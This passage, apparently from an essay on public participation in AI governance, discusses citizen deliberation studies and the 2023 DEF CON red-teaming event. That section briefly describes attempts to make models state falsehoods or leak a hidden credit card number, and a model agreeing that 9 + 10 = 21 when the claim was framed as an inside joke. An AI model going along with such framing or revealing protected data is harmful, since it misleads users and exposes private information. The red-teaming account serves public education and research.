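So far, AI-Voyager provides better evidence of how people question a rule than of whether their questions can change it. The participants were few, young, and mostly frequent users of AI. The researchers sorted the answers into themes but didn't score participants' knowledge, so the study doesn't show how much they learned. The researchers also didn't test the tools for editing a bill and publishing the result, and no legislature has agreed to read what people write.

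### Learning by looking for faults

People might also learn about AI by trying to make it fail. In August 2023, organisers at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, invited visitors to attack eight language models from companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Players had 50 minutes to attempt some of 21 challenges, such as getting a model to make a false claim or reveal a hidden credit card number, and won points for succeeding. The 2,244 people who took part produced more than 17,000 conversations. If they all used their full time, they spent about 1,870 hours in total, close to the budget in the earlier example.

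This task teaches something that ranking answers doesn't, because a player has to know what a failure would look like and work out how to cause one. A rater chooses between two answers and never learns whether either was true. One student got a model to say that 9 + 10 = 21 by first presenting it as an inside joke. She discovered for herself that a chatbot may go along with a user who is wrong, which is more useful than learning the definition of "hallucination".

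The companies obtained examples of their models failing, and researchers later received the conversations to study. But the organisers measured the models, and their counts of players, conversations and successful attacks don't measure what anybody learned. A player could earn points by repeating a trick without understanding it. To measure learning, the organisers could have shown players a mixture of true and false answers before and after the session and asked which ones to trust. The test would need true answers because someone who had merely become suspicious of everything would catch every error but also reject a lot of good information.

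Hunting for faults also gives people little chance to set values. The organisers decided in advance what counted as a failure, so a player who thought a model *should* discuss a forbidden subject couldn't win points by saying so.

### Which features of a design have evidence behind them

Worked cases have the best support for doing both. AI-Voyager's participants found gaps in the bills by imagining particular situations, and Anthropic's "least scary" principle caused trouble because nobody had asked voters about ghost stories. But cases alone are not enough, because OpenAI had to guess the general rule behind each ranking. It seems best to show people a rule with several cases it would decide, including one with an unattractive result. A developer could test this by giving half its participants only the rule and the other half the rule with the cases, then comparing their votes.

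There is less evidence about explaining trade-offs. Support for fining platforms hardly changed in Taiwan, where people discussed competing policies, while opinions about AI glasses changed a lot. People may already have made up their minds about fines, or the objections may have been weak. People also need to be able to use the explanation. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) argues that transparency is meaningful when it fits people's lives and connects understanding with the possibility of action. By that standard, telling participants that a safer chatbot will refuse more requests helps only if they can then say how many refusals they would accept.

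Discussion usually comes with briefings and experts, so the organisers of the Snohomish assembly and Meta's forums can't tell which of these changed people's minds. Organisers will soon have more opportunities to find out. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign launched in 2026, proposes to make community assemblies and global citizen deliberation part of the international governance of AI. In September it was designing a toolkit for communities that want to hold their own assemblies. If many towns used the same toolkit, some could send out the briefing without holding a discussion, and organisers could compare the results.

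Reporting back to participants makes sense, but it has been tested very little. Youngblood told The Herald that people who speak at ordinary public meetings often have an effect but get no feedback showing it. Without feedback, they may conclude that taking part is pointless. Feedback can also teach people about government, as when a participant learns that the council rejected her proposal because of a state law. A short survey a few months later, sent to some participants before they receive the report and to others after, would show whether the report makes a difference.

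A prior commitment can be weak or strong. The Snohomish council agreed to respond, so it could still say no. Winterthur, Switzerland, made a stronger commitment with its Kultur Komitee. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes the 2023/2024 round, in which 37 randomly selected residents discussed and decided how to spend part of the city's cultural funding. A mistake there costs a limited amount of money, and a new committee can correct it in the next round.

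An AI company could limit the harm from a mistake in the same way, by letting a panel decide one default setting for six months. It could also promise a written reply to anything else the panel recommends. Snohomish doesn't show whether such a promise makes members take the work more seriously, because everyone there received the same promise.
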